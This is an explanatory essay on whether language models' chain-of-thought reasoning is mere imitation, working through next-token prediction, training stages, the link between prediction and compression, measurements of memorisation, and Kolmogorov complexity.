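# Language models as compressed human text, and whether their chain-of-thought reasoning is imitation

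## Background: next-token prediction, chain of thought, and the argument from compression to imitation

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. A computer can produce an essay, a program or an answer to a question by choosing one of those words, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Models answer many hard questions better when they write out intermediate steps first, and developers now train models to do so without being asked. These steps read like a person's reasoning, but people disagree about whether the steps are actually reasoning.

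One argument that chain-of-thought reasoning is imitation starts from how language models learn. Training a model to predict text is mathematically the same task as training it to compress text. Some conclude from this that a model can only recombine patterns of reasoning that people had already written down.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and predicts tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Most tokens in English are whole words, but words in other languages are split more often. For example, the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, whose 12 words become 27 tokens.

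Their example of prediction is the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. If it picks "all", the program adds it to the phrase and runs the model again on the longer text, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. An answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand such rounds. In each round, the model's input includes the user's question and everything the model has generated so far, such as a number from twenty tokens earlier.

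A language model also answers questions by predicting the next token. Given "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" and a cue that an answer should follow, a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin" after "Charles". Jurafsky and Martin attribute this to the many lists of questions and answers in the training text.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion of them, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. During training a program feeds the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that in fact came next, and shifts the parameters slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the log loss, or cross-entropy: the average of minus the logarithm of the probability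 the model gave to the token that came next. For a text of *n* tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

If the phrase above continues with "all", the model's loss on that token is −log₂ 0.44, or about 1.18 bits. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 3.64 bits. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. The unit is the bit because the logarithm is base 2. The total loss over a text is also the number of bits it takes to store the text using the model's predictions, so a model that predicts the text better can compress it into fewer bits.

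Some tokens are hard to predict without grammar, facts or arithmetic, although this procedure doesn't explicitly include any of them. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The square root of 4 is", which continues with 2, and another sentence that is completed with the name of the author of *A Room of One's Own*.

### The stages of training

Developers call this first stage pretraining. They call the text it uses the training corpus and the model it produces a base model. A base model continues text but does not yet answer people. In a typical case from *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a base model asked for the capital of France may respond with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because one quiz question usually follows another in the corpus.

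Fine-tuning on worked examples changes that. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to predict the responses, again by raising the probability of each token the demonstrator wrote. If the model is meant to solve problems, the examples include solutions written out in steps. Verma calls this stage imitation, without qualification, and describes a model fine-tuned on records of expert web searches, in which a person saw thin results and tried a better query. On a real question, the model searched once, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma concludes that it had learned what searching looks like but not when another search is worthwhile. This is one practitioner's anecdote, but it shows what people in the field mean when they contrast imitation with judgement.

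Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no demonstrations. The model samples its own solutions to a problem, a checking program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. The algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses, Group Relative Policy Optimization, shows how little information this takes. For each question the model writes a group of solutions, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and each receives a reward *r*. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each solution:

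$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct solutions and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. The reward depends only on the outcome, so it doesn't require the steps to resemble a human solution.

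Many developers add a preference-tuning stage between fine-tuning and RLVR. In this stage, the model learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has chosen one answer over the other.

Few companies publish what goes into each stage of training, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists everything. The institute pretrained its base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text. It then ran a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens with more mathematics and code, and a shorter stage to accustom the models to long documents. Fine-tuning, preference tuning and RLVR followed, with gains at each stage. For the larger model, producing the base model took about 47 days and the later stages about 9. The midtraining text deliberately includes "thinking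 traces", long records of step-by-step reasoning, to prepare the model for the later stages. This bears on any claim about what models find in their corpus, because such a model has been trained on written-out reasoning in both midtraining and fine-tuning before RLVR begins.

### Chain of thought

Writing out steps before answering began as a way around a limit of the architecture. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation in one pass, however hard the problem. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suspected that this was partly why models did badly at long sums, and trained them to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with nothing to carry, and then gives the answer,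 86. It can use as many tokens as the sum needs, and it can look back at the carry instead of holding it in its internal activations. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models on numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer numbers, while those with one improved steadily as model size increased.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect from ordinary language and without any further training. They defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output, and they obtained it by putting a few solved examples, eight in most of their arithmetic tests, in front of the question. One of their problems concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.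 Prompted with bare questions and answers, the model replied 27. Prompted with worked examples, it wrote a chain that runs, in shortened form:

> 23 apples at first, 20 used: 23 − 20 = 3. Then 6 more: 3 + 6 = 9. Answer: 9.

Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems. It did not help models with fewer than roughly 100 billion parameters, which wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense.

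The examples turned out to be unnecessary. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added only the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked it for the answer. With a version of GPT-3, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. Some later writers still distinguish scratchpads from chains of thought. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the scratchpad as a workspace that stores results for later steps to reuse, and the chain of thought as a sequence in which intermediate values merely appear one after another.

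The chains of thought described so far came from prompts or examples. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before it responds. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI has since deprecated o1, but such models, called reasoning models, are now common.

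OpenAI disclosed little about the training, but DeepSeek disclosed much more a few months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a base model without any fine-tuning, rewarding correct answers and adherence to a simple format. Average accuracy on the same AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. As training went on, the chains grew longer and the model increasingly revisited its own steps, often with the word "wait". It also mixed English and Chinese in a single chain. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek therefore began with thousands of readable examples and alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. A peer-reviewed account by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* that September.

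### The argument

Set out in full, the argument from compression to imitation has four premises.

1. Training makes a language model a compressed statistical description of human text.
2. Such a description holds only patterns that are already in the text.
3. Reproducing patterns of reasoning text is not inference.
4. A chain of thought does no more than reproduce such patterns.

The conclusion is that the reasoning a model displays is not genuine inference.

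Premises 3 and 4 imply the conclusion by themselves. Premises 1 and 2, the claims about compression, support premise 4. If a model contains only patterns from its corpus, it has nothing else to draw on when it writes a chain of thought. Refuting the claims about compression therefore removes a reason to believe premise 4 but does not show that it is false. Experiments might still support it, for instance by showing that chains go wrong as soon as a problem looks unfamiliar. Premise 3, by contrast, depends largely on what one means by inference.

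Papers often state versions of this reasoning in passing, as if it were common knowledge. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025), a paper about checking blockchain contract code, says that language models capture "statistical regularities from massive text corpora" and continue learned patterns instead of performing explicit symbolic inference. It adds that suitable prompts can still produce behaviour that resembles step-by-step reasoning.

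Shao and Cheng (2025) defend this view in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*. They liken pretraining to behavioural cloning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. In pretraining, the passages of reasoning in the corpus take the place of those actions. On their account, an instruction to think step by step acts as a constraint that steers the model towards text like the passages in the corpus that set out a problem in stages. Each stage the model writes then becomes part of the context for the next. Kojima and colleagues had taken the success of this instruction as a hint of broad, untapped abilities, whereas Shao and Cheng think the instruction prompts recall.

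Shao and Cheng illustrate the point with addition. They argue that a model may add three-digit numbers correctly by imitating the carrying steps it has seen, but would probably fail in a radically different system of symbols because it could not derive that system's rules from first principles. They did not test this prediction. Their argument is theoretical throughout, and they describe as hypothetical their table comparing a true reasoner with a model that imitates one.

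Their target is also chain-of-thought prompting, and they trace the steps back to pretraining. Anyone extending the argument to o1 or R1-Zero has to defend premise 4 for chains shaped by training that rewards right answers. DeepSeek left fine-tuning out of R1-Zero because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. Opponents of the argument cite these newer models. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) defends the claim in its title by pointing to models that try a path, find an error and work towards a solution. It argues that this is closer to real problem-solving than the plain text prediction of earlier systems.

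### Whether the text reports what produced the answer

People who ask whether a chain of thought is "real" may instead be asking whether the displayed text shows what determined the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. Wei and colleagues treated the two questions separately in 2022. They left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", and elsewhere described the chain as a window that suggests how the model might have reached its answer, while admitting that nobody could yet fully characterise the computations behind it. OpenAI similarly said that o1's chain of thought would let the company "read the mind" of the model only if the chain was faithful and legible.

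The apple problem shows that whether a model performs inference is a separate question from whether its written chain is faithful. A model might work out 9 in its internal layers, by a procedure that anyone would accept as inference, before it writes a word. If it then added the subtraction and the addition because solutions usually contain them, the chain would be unfaithful even though the model had inferred the answer. Alternatively, the model might produce each line by recalling similar lines from its corpus, while the written 3 still feeds into the sum 3 + 6, so that a different number there would have changed the answer. That chain would be faithful, but still imitation on Shao and Cheng's view.

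## In what sense a language model compresses its training text, and how much it keeps

Premise 1 of the argument from compression to imitation is that training makes a language model a compressed statistical description of human text. Whether that is true depends on the kind of compression. A computer can recover the original exactly from a lossless format, such as a zip file, but only an approximation from a lossy one, such as a JPEG. A theorem links prediction to lossless compression. The popular idea that a chatbot is a blurred copy of the web is about lossy compression, and judging it requires evidence about what particular models have kept.

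### From probabilities to bits

A code gives each possible message its own string of bits. To save space, it should give short strings to common messages and long strings to rare ones, and in 1948 Claude Shannon worked out how far this can go. By his source coding theorem, if messages *x* occur with probabilities *P(x)*, no lossless code can average fewer bits per message than the entropy

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

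The best code uses about −log₂ *P(x)* bits for message *x*, so a message with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10.

The limit exists because short strings are scarce. For a receiver to tell where one string ends and the next begins, no string may be the start of another. Using the string 01 rules out every longer string that starts with 01, which is a quarter of all possible strings. In general, a string of ℓ bits uses up 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> of a total supply of 1. This limit is called Kraft's inequality. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) conclude from it, in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, that every probability distribution defines a code and every code defines something close to a probability distribution.

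Nobody has the true probabilities of English text, so a real code has to use a model's probabilities *Q* instead. Its average cost is then the cross-entropy:

$$H(P,Q) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 Q(x) = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits needed because of errors in the model's probabilities. It is zero if the probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. Better training can reduce it, but no model can bring the total below *H(P)*.

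Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns a model's predictions into such a code. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8.

1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the tokens that could come first, giving each a share equal to its probability. The actual first token gets half of the interval, say from 0 to 0.5.
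2. The encoder keeps that half and divides it in the same way, using the model's probabilities for the second token. The actual second token gets a quarter of it, say from 0.125 to 0.25.
3. The third token gets 80% of what is left, say from 0.125 to 0.225.

Any number in this last interval identifies all three tokens, so the encoder picks one that takes few binary digits to write. Here the four bits 0010 are enough, because every binary fraction that begins with them lies between 0.125 and 0.1875. The decoder runs the same model, divides the interval in the same way and checks at each step which token's share contains the number.

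The final interval has a width of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. Each further bit halves the range of numbers that a string could stand for, so an interval of width *w* takes about −log₂ *w* bits to pin down. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, which gives

$$-\log_2(0.5\times 0.25\times 0.8) = 1 + 2 + 0.32 \approx 3.3 \text{ bits}$$

Those three terms are the model's losses on the three tokens. A worse model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5 would need 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 bits. The actual string in the first case has 4 bits because a string can't contain a third of a bit, but this rounding adds only a bit or two to the whole text, however long it is. For a text of *n* tokens, the code length is therefore *n* times the average log loss. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) concludes that developers who minimise log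 loss are already training for maximum compression.

Any compression program can also be turned into a text generator. If adding a certain letter to a text makes its compressed file ℓ bits longer, we can give that letter a probability of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> and choose letters according to these probabilities. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, a common compression program, and used it to fill in the missing halves of pictures. Its completions were much noisier than a language model's.

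Even gzip counts as a predictor in this sense, so we can infer little from the theorem about what is inside a language model. A table of letter frequencies is a compressor, and so is a program that predicts the answers to sums by calculating them. Log loss measures how short a code the predictions allow, regardless of how the predictor makes them.

### Compression rates with and without the model

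Delétang and colleagues measured how well some models of the time and conventional compression programs compressed a billion bytes of English Wikipedia from 2006. The largest model was Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They gave the models the text in chunks of 2,048 bytes and the conventional programs the whole file. The rates below give the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

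| Compressor | Without its parameters | With its parameters |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 (used in 7zip) | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

The last figure is so large because seventy billion parameters at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, which is 140 times the size of the text. Delétang and colleagues trained the small transformer on the first tenth of the same file, and it compressed the file better than gzip even with its parameters included.

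These models are old, but their compression rates are still the usual reference. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, report that language models compress Wikipedia to about 10% of its original size, while gzip compresses most text to about 33%. They also halved the compressed size of chatbot answers by fine-tuning the compressing model on similar text.

Chinchilla also compressed data unlike its training text. The paper's results table shows that it reduced patches of photographs to 48.0% of their size and recorded speech to 21.0%, though the abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%. By either set of figures, Chinchilla beat the image format PNG (58.5%) and the audio format FLAC (30.3%), if the size of its parameters is not counted. It made random data, which no method can compress, slightly larger.

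This is some evidence against premise 2, which says that a compressed description of text holds only patterns already in the text. Chinchilla was trained on web text, books and code, and Delétang and colleagues thought it unlikely, though possible, that this corpus included images or audio written out as text. They attribute the result to in-context learning, in which a model adapts to its input without changing its parameters. The small transformer trained only on Wikipedia could not do this and roughly doubled the size of the images. But Chinchilla's result doesn't require anything like reasoning. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and a model that had learned from text to expect repetition could exploit that.

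### Two ways to charge for the model

A receiver who doesn't have the model can't decode the message, so a fair comparison has to charge for the model somehow. The obvious way is a two-part code. The sender transmits the parameters θ, at a cost of *L(θ)* bits, and then the text as encoded with them:

$$L_{\text{two-part}} = L(\theta) - \sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

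This is how Delétang and colleagues arrived at 14,008%.

The other way is a prequential, or online, code, which never transmits the parameters. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a network, its initial parameters and a training procedure. The sender encodes the first block of text with the untrained network, which predicts badly, so this block costs many bits. The receiver decodes it, and then both train their copies of the network on it. They now have identical, slightly better networks, which they use for the second block, and so on to the end. The total cost is

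$$L_{\text{preq}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2 p_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

where θ<sub>t−1</sub> stands for the parameters after training on everything before the current block (or before the current token, if the blocks are one token long). At the end the receiver has both the text and the trained model.

Neural networks can compress data under one of the two codes and expand it under the other. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared the codes on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The receiver already has the images and needs only the labels, which identify the digit in each image. Sending the labels without a model takes 199,000 bits. A two-part code with 32 bits per parameter took over 8.6 million, more than 40 times as many. A prequential code took about 4,100, or 2% of the bits needed without a model.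 The networks were similarly accurate on new images, at 98.4% for the two-part code and 99.5% for the prequential one.

Blier and Ollivier point out that one can encode the same model in many ways, and that a good model needs only one short encoding. A two-part code may therefore be huge only because it wastefully writes out every digit of every parameter. The length of the prequential code instead depends on the mistakes a network makes while it is still learning. Yang and colleagues call the extra length due to these mistakes the regret, which is the prequential code length minus the code length of the same data under the final model. On two standard image datasets, they found correlations above 0.9 between the regret and how much worse a network did on new images than on its training images.

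*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this quantity as the area between the training loss curve and its final level. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters trains once through a trillion tokens, with a loss that averages 2.05 bits per token and ends at 2.00. The excess of 0.05 bits per token adds up to 50 billion bits, while writing out the parameters at 16 bits each would take 160 billion.

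The result depends on the text as much as on the code. Chinchilla does badly on the two-part test because the savings on one gigabyte of text are far too small to offset the size of its parameters. Delétang and colleagues estimated that a large model needs terabytes. A prequential code could not achieve Chinchilla's 8.3% either, since a receiver can't train Chinchilla from one gigabyte of Wikipedia. But premise 1 is about the training corpus, which is much larger. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 6.5 trillion bits, or about 0.43 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. Without any prediction, it takes nearly 17 bits to specify a token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Even a very large model can therefore comfortably pass the stricter two-part test on its own training corpus.

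So premise 1 holds in the lossless sense, but compressing data is different from storing it. A model compresses text only to the extent that it finds patterns that recur. An image classifier can learn the label of every training image even if the labels were assigned at random. Blier and Ollivier showed that this doesn't compress the labels. Once the bits needed to describe the model are counted, the code is no shorter than one based on guessing. Random labels have no patterns to exploit, so the network has to store each one separately, which takes as many bits as sending them.

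### The weights as a lossy copy

The receiver needs both the encoded string and the model to recover a text exactly. Chinchilla's string for the gigabyte of Wikipedia would be 83 megabytes long. Developers never produce such a string for a training corpus. They keep only the parameters, also called weights, and the lossless theorem doesn't establish how much of the corpus one could recover from those alone.

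The best-known answer comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. He begins with a Xerox photocopier that a German construction company used to copy a floor plan. The three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored one image for labels that looked alike. The wrong numbers were harder to notice than blurry ones would have been, because they were sharp.

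Chiang then imagines someone who is about to lose access to the internet and wants to keep a copy of the web on a server with only 1% of the space needed. Lossless compression can't make the text small enough, so this person writes a program that stores statistical regularities of the text and reconstructs the gist of it on request. Chiang thinks ChatGPT is much like this program. On his view, its false statements are compression artefacts like the copied room label, and they are hard to spot for the same reason. He also explains that ChatGPT's paraphrases impress people because we think a student who puts an idea in her own words has understood it, while one who recites the textbook may not have. But a lossy compressor has to paraphrase because it can't recite, so its paraphrases aren't the same evidence of understanding as a student's.

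Chiang accepts that compression can lead to something like understanding. He says the best way to compress a file of a million sums would be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which could also solve sums that weren't in the file. But he doubts that language models have done this. GPT-3 could usually add and subtract two-digit numbers but got only about 10% right with five digits, and its mistakes suggested that it wasn't carrying the 1. Most of its correct answers were not on the web, so it wasn't just looking them up. Chiang concludes that it had learned a superficial approximation of arithmetic. This makes the compression analogy a testable claim about which regularities a model has kept, which is much stronger than the complaint that models copy.

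The arithmetic is now weak support for Chiang's analogy, because GPT-3 was answering without intermediate steps, which Nye and colleagues had already shown to help with long sums. Chiang also said the analogy would no longer apply if models could write text good enough to train new models on, which he thought would take a major breakthrough. RLVR goes some way towards this, since the model learns from its own solutions, but the checker adds information that the model's text doesn't contain.

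In *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho accepts Chiang's comparison but draws a different conclusion from it. He treats compression as replacing one probability distribution with a similar one that has a shorter description. JPEG discards fine detail, so many different photographs end up as the same compressed image. Training a language model replaces the distribution of the training texts with the one the network represents. Cho calls any mismatch between the two distributions lossy, whether something probable becomes improbable or something improbable becomes probable.

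A model with no mismatch would give probability only to the texts in its training set, so it could never write a new sentence. The mismatch that lets a model make up a false citation also lets it answer a question nobody has asked before. We don't want a JPEG to contain anything that wasn't in the original photograph, but we often want a language model to produce text that wasn't in its training set, which Cho calls generalisation. If he is right, calling a model lossy doesn't show that its answers are degraded copies of human ones. One still has to ask which new texts it makes probable and why. As Cho acknowledges, his account describes whole distributions, so it doesn't measure how many bits a model holds about any one text.

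What counts as a loss is also less clear for text. Rinberg and colleagues note that a compressed photograph can be compared with a definite original, while someone who asks a chatbot a question usually wants a good answer and doesn't mind how it is worded. They had a model rewrite answers more briefly before compressing them, reducing them to about 3% of their original size. Most of the wording was lost, but whether anything of value was lost depends on what the reader needed.

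In *The Fallacy of Compression* (2026), the legal scholar Matthew Sag objects to the analogy for a different reason. In the copyright case Bartz v. Anthropic, the plaintiffs' expert had argued that training compresses the expressive content of books into a model, which then merely repeats it. Sag calls the term "technically accurate but thoroughly misleading". An MP3 or JPEG encoder discards the same kinds of information from every file, following fixed rules about what people won't notice, and the result is nearly as good as the original. A language model has no such rules, and may keep one work word for word and almost nothing of another. Repeated copies make memorisation more likely, but nobody can predict which works a model will retain. Sag thinks the word compression lets people avoid the empirical question of how much a model has kept.

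Sag is writing about copyright, but his objection also applies to the argument about reasoning. Someone who argues that a model must be replaying patterns because it is a compressed copy is assuming that it is one, which has to be established by measurement.

### Measuring memory in bits

The usual test for memorisation is whether a model can reproduce a passage from its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, argue that this test isn't enough, because a model may produce the right text without having stored it. Their example is a training passage containing a request for the value of 2<sup>100</sup> and the 31-digit answer. A model that can multiply could write those digits without having seen the passage.

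They therefore define memorisation through code length. They take a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language and the world, and ask how many bits the trained model saves on a passage compared with it. In simplified form, for a passage *x*,

$$\text{memorisation}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\text{trained}}(x),\; p_{\text{reference}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

If the reference model needs 150 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 40, the trained model has memorised 110 bits specific to that passage. If the reference model needs just as few bits, the trained model has memorised nothing specific to the passage, and its success counts as generalisation. For example, if the reference model could work out the digits of 2<sup>100</sup>, the trained model's ability to produce them would not count as memorisation.

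To measure how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues first trained models on random tokens, which have no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information, and a model could compress it only by memorising it. As they enlarged the dataset, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 of these sequences.

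Numerical precision made little difference. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised its average capacity from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. This helps explain why neural networks compress so poorly under the two-part code, which counts all 16 or 32 bits of each parameter even though most of them aren't storing data.

Morris and colleagues trained models on real web text with duplicates removed. The models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity. When trained on more data than they had room for, they memorised less and got better at predicting new text. The paper links this change to "grokking", a delayed shift from memorising to generalising. One explanation it mentions is that a model without room for every passage has to share information between them. With the largest datasets, the models reproduced training passages about as often as passages they had never seen,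 so their apparent recall in that experiment was successful prediction.

At the estimated 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold roughly 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a Llama model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, so it could hold about 0.002 bits per token. If lossless compression of the corpus takes 2 bits per token, the model has room for about a thousandth of the compressed text. By comparison, Chiang's imaginary server had room for one part in a hundred.

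This calculation extrapolates from much smaller models. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models of at most 20 million parameters, and the Llama model is 400 times larger. They also trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but only to check a related forecast of how well a model's loss can be used to tell whether a passage was in its training data. Most of the forecasts were close, and the worst was off by about nine points out of 100. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter may also be too low, since training may not find the best way to use the parameters. An earlier estimate, based on stored facts, was about 2 bits. But an 8-billion-parameter model would need hundreds of times the estimated capacity to hold its corpus in any detail, and 16 bits per parameter isn't enough room for that, so the weights as a whole can't be even a fairly blurry copy of the corpus.

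### Books that some models hold almost whole

A model that keeps an average of 0.002 bits per token can still hold some texts in full. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data.

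But the same model had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For about 43% of the Harry Potter book, it would continue a passage word for word at least half the time. Cooper and colleagues also got the model to generate the entire 304-page book in order, with a similarity to the original of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Llama 3.1 70B can therefore reproduce text from these books exactly, contrary to Chiang's claim about his compressed web that "you'll never get an exact match".

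Cooper and colleagues tested whether the model was just good at guessing how a novel continues, using books published in 2025, after its training had ended. They could extract nothing except copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tried Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. From one book, it reproduced only famous passages that appear all over the internet, such as verses from the King James Bible. The long matches in Llama are therefore memory in Morris and colleagues' sense.

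The results vary widely, as Sag's objection implies. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, could reproduce about 4% and 6%. None of the models could reproduce more than 0.4% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Books3. Larger models generally memorised more than smaller ones, and newer Llama models more than older ones of the same size. The heavily memorised books are often popular, and passages memorised by models from several companies tend to be quoted on many websites.

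These figures probably understate how much the models hold, because the tests on the 200 books counted a passage only if the model could reproduce it exactly. In a later paper, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found many more extractable passages when they allowed small differences.

All of this is consistent with the low average. Suppose a novel is 100,000 tokens long, and a model that had never seen it would need 2 bits per token to encode it. Memorising the whole novel then takes 200,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model can hold about 252 billion bits, so the novel uses less than a millionth of its capacity. A model can store thousands of books this way and still have room for only a tiny part of its corpus.

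The same is presumably true of written-out reasoning. A famous proof or puzzle appears on many websites, often with nearly the same solution, and a model may well have memorised that solution. If the model then writes it out as its chain of thought, it is recalling the steps, however sensible they look. The model is much less likely to have memorised in full a homework problem that appeared only once in its training text. To solve that problem, or a new one like it, the model usually has to rely on something it learned from many texts, and we can't tell from its storage capacity whether that is a form of words or a method.

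## Whether predicting text well requires modelling what produced it

According to an old idea from the theory of computation, the shortest description of some data is often the process that generated it, even if the data contain no description of that process. A model that compressed text well enough would then have to capture something of the process that produced it, such as the rules of arithmetic used to work out a page of sums. This counts against premise 2, that a compressed description of human text holds only patterns already in the text.

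### The shortest program

Andrey Kolmogorov made this idea precise in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here *U* is a fixed computer that can run any program, and |*p*| is the program's length in bits. Switching programming languages changes *K* by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has very low complexity. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs to describe them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits or more.

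Chiang's example of a file of sums can be made exact. Take a table of all the sums of two three-digit numbers, with lines such as 123+456=579. It has 900 × 900 = 810,000 lines and about 10.2 million characters. This Python program prints the whole table:

```
for a in range(100,1000):
 for b in range(100,1000):
  print(f"{a}+{b}={a+b}")
```

The program has 78 characters, so it is about 130,000 times shorter than the table. It relies on Python's built-in addition, but defining column addition with carrying would add only a few hundred characters. If we change each 1000 to 10000, the program also prints four-digit sums that are not in the table.

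The example shows that premise 2 is ambiguous. The rule for addition is a regularity in the table, so in one sense it is "already in the text", although no line states it. If premise 2 includes such patterns, it is true but doesn't show that chains of thought are imitation, because a model that had found this rule could solve new sums. To support that claim, the premise has to refer to narrower patterns, such as how people word their sums and solutions. Whether a model can compress text well by learning only those patterns depends on how it learns.

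The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner in the 1960s. His predictor considers every program whose output begins with the text so far, and gives a program of length |*p*| a weight of 2<sup>−|p|</sup>:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

The probability that symbol *s* comes next is *M(xs)/M(x)*, so short programs count for most. Suppose a text really comes from a source μ that some program of *K*(μ) bits can simulate. That program guarantees the text a weight of at least 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> μ(*x*), apart from a constant factor. Taking logarithms gives

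$$-\log_2 M(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu)$$

up to a constant. Solomonoff's predictor therefore wastes at most about *K*(μ) bits compared with someone who knows the source, however long the text is. The program for the table takes 78 × 8 = 624 bits. Whenever a predictor gives the right continuation a probability below one half, it loses more than one bit, so this one could make only about 600 such mistakes in 810,000 lines. It would have to learn to add.

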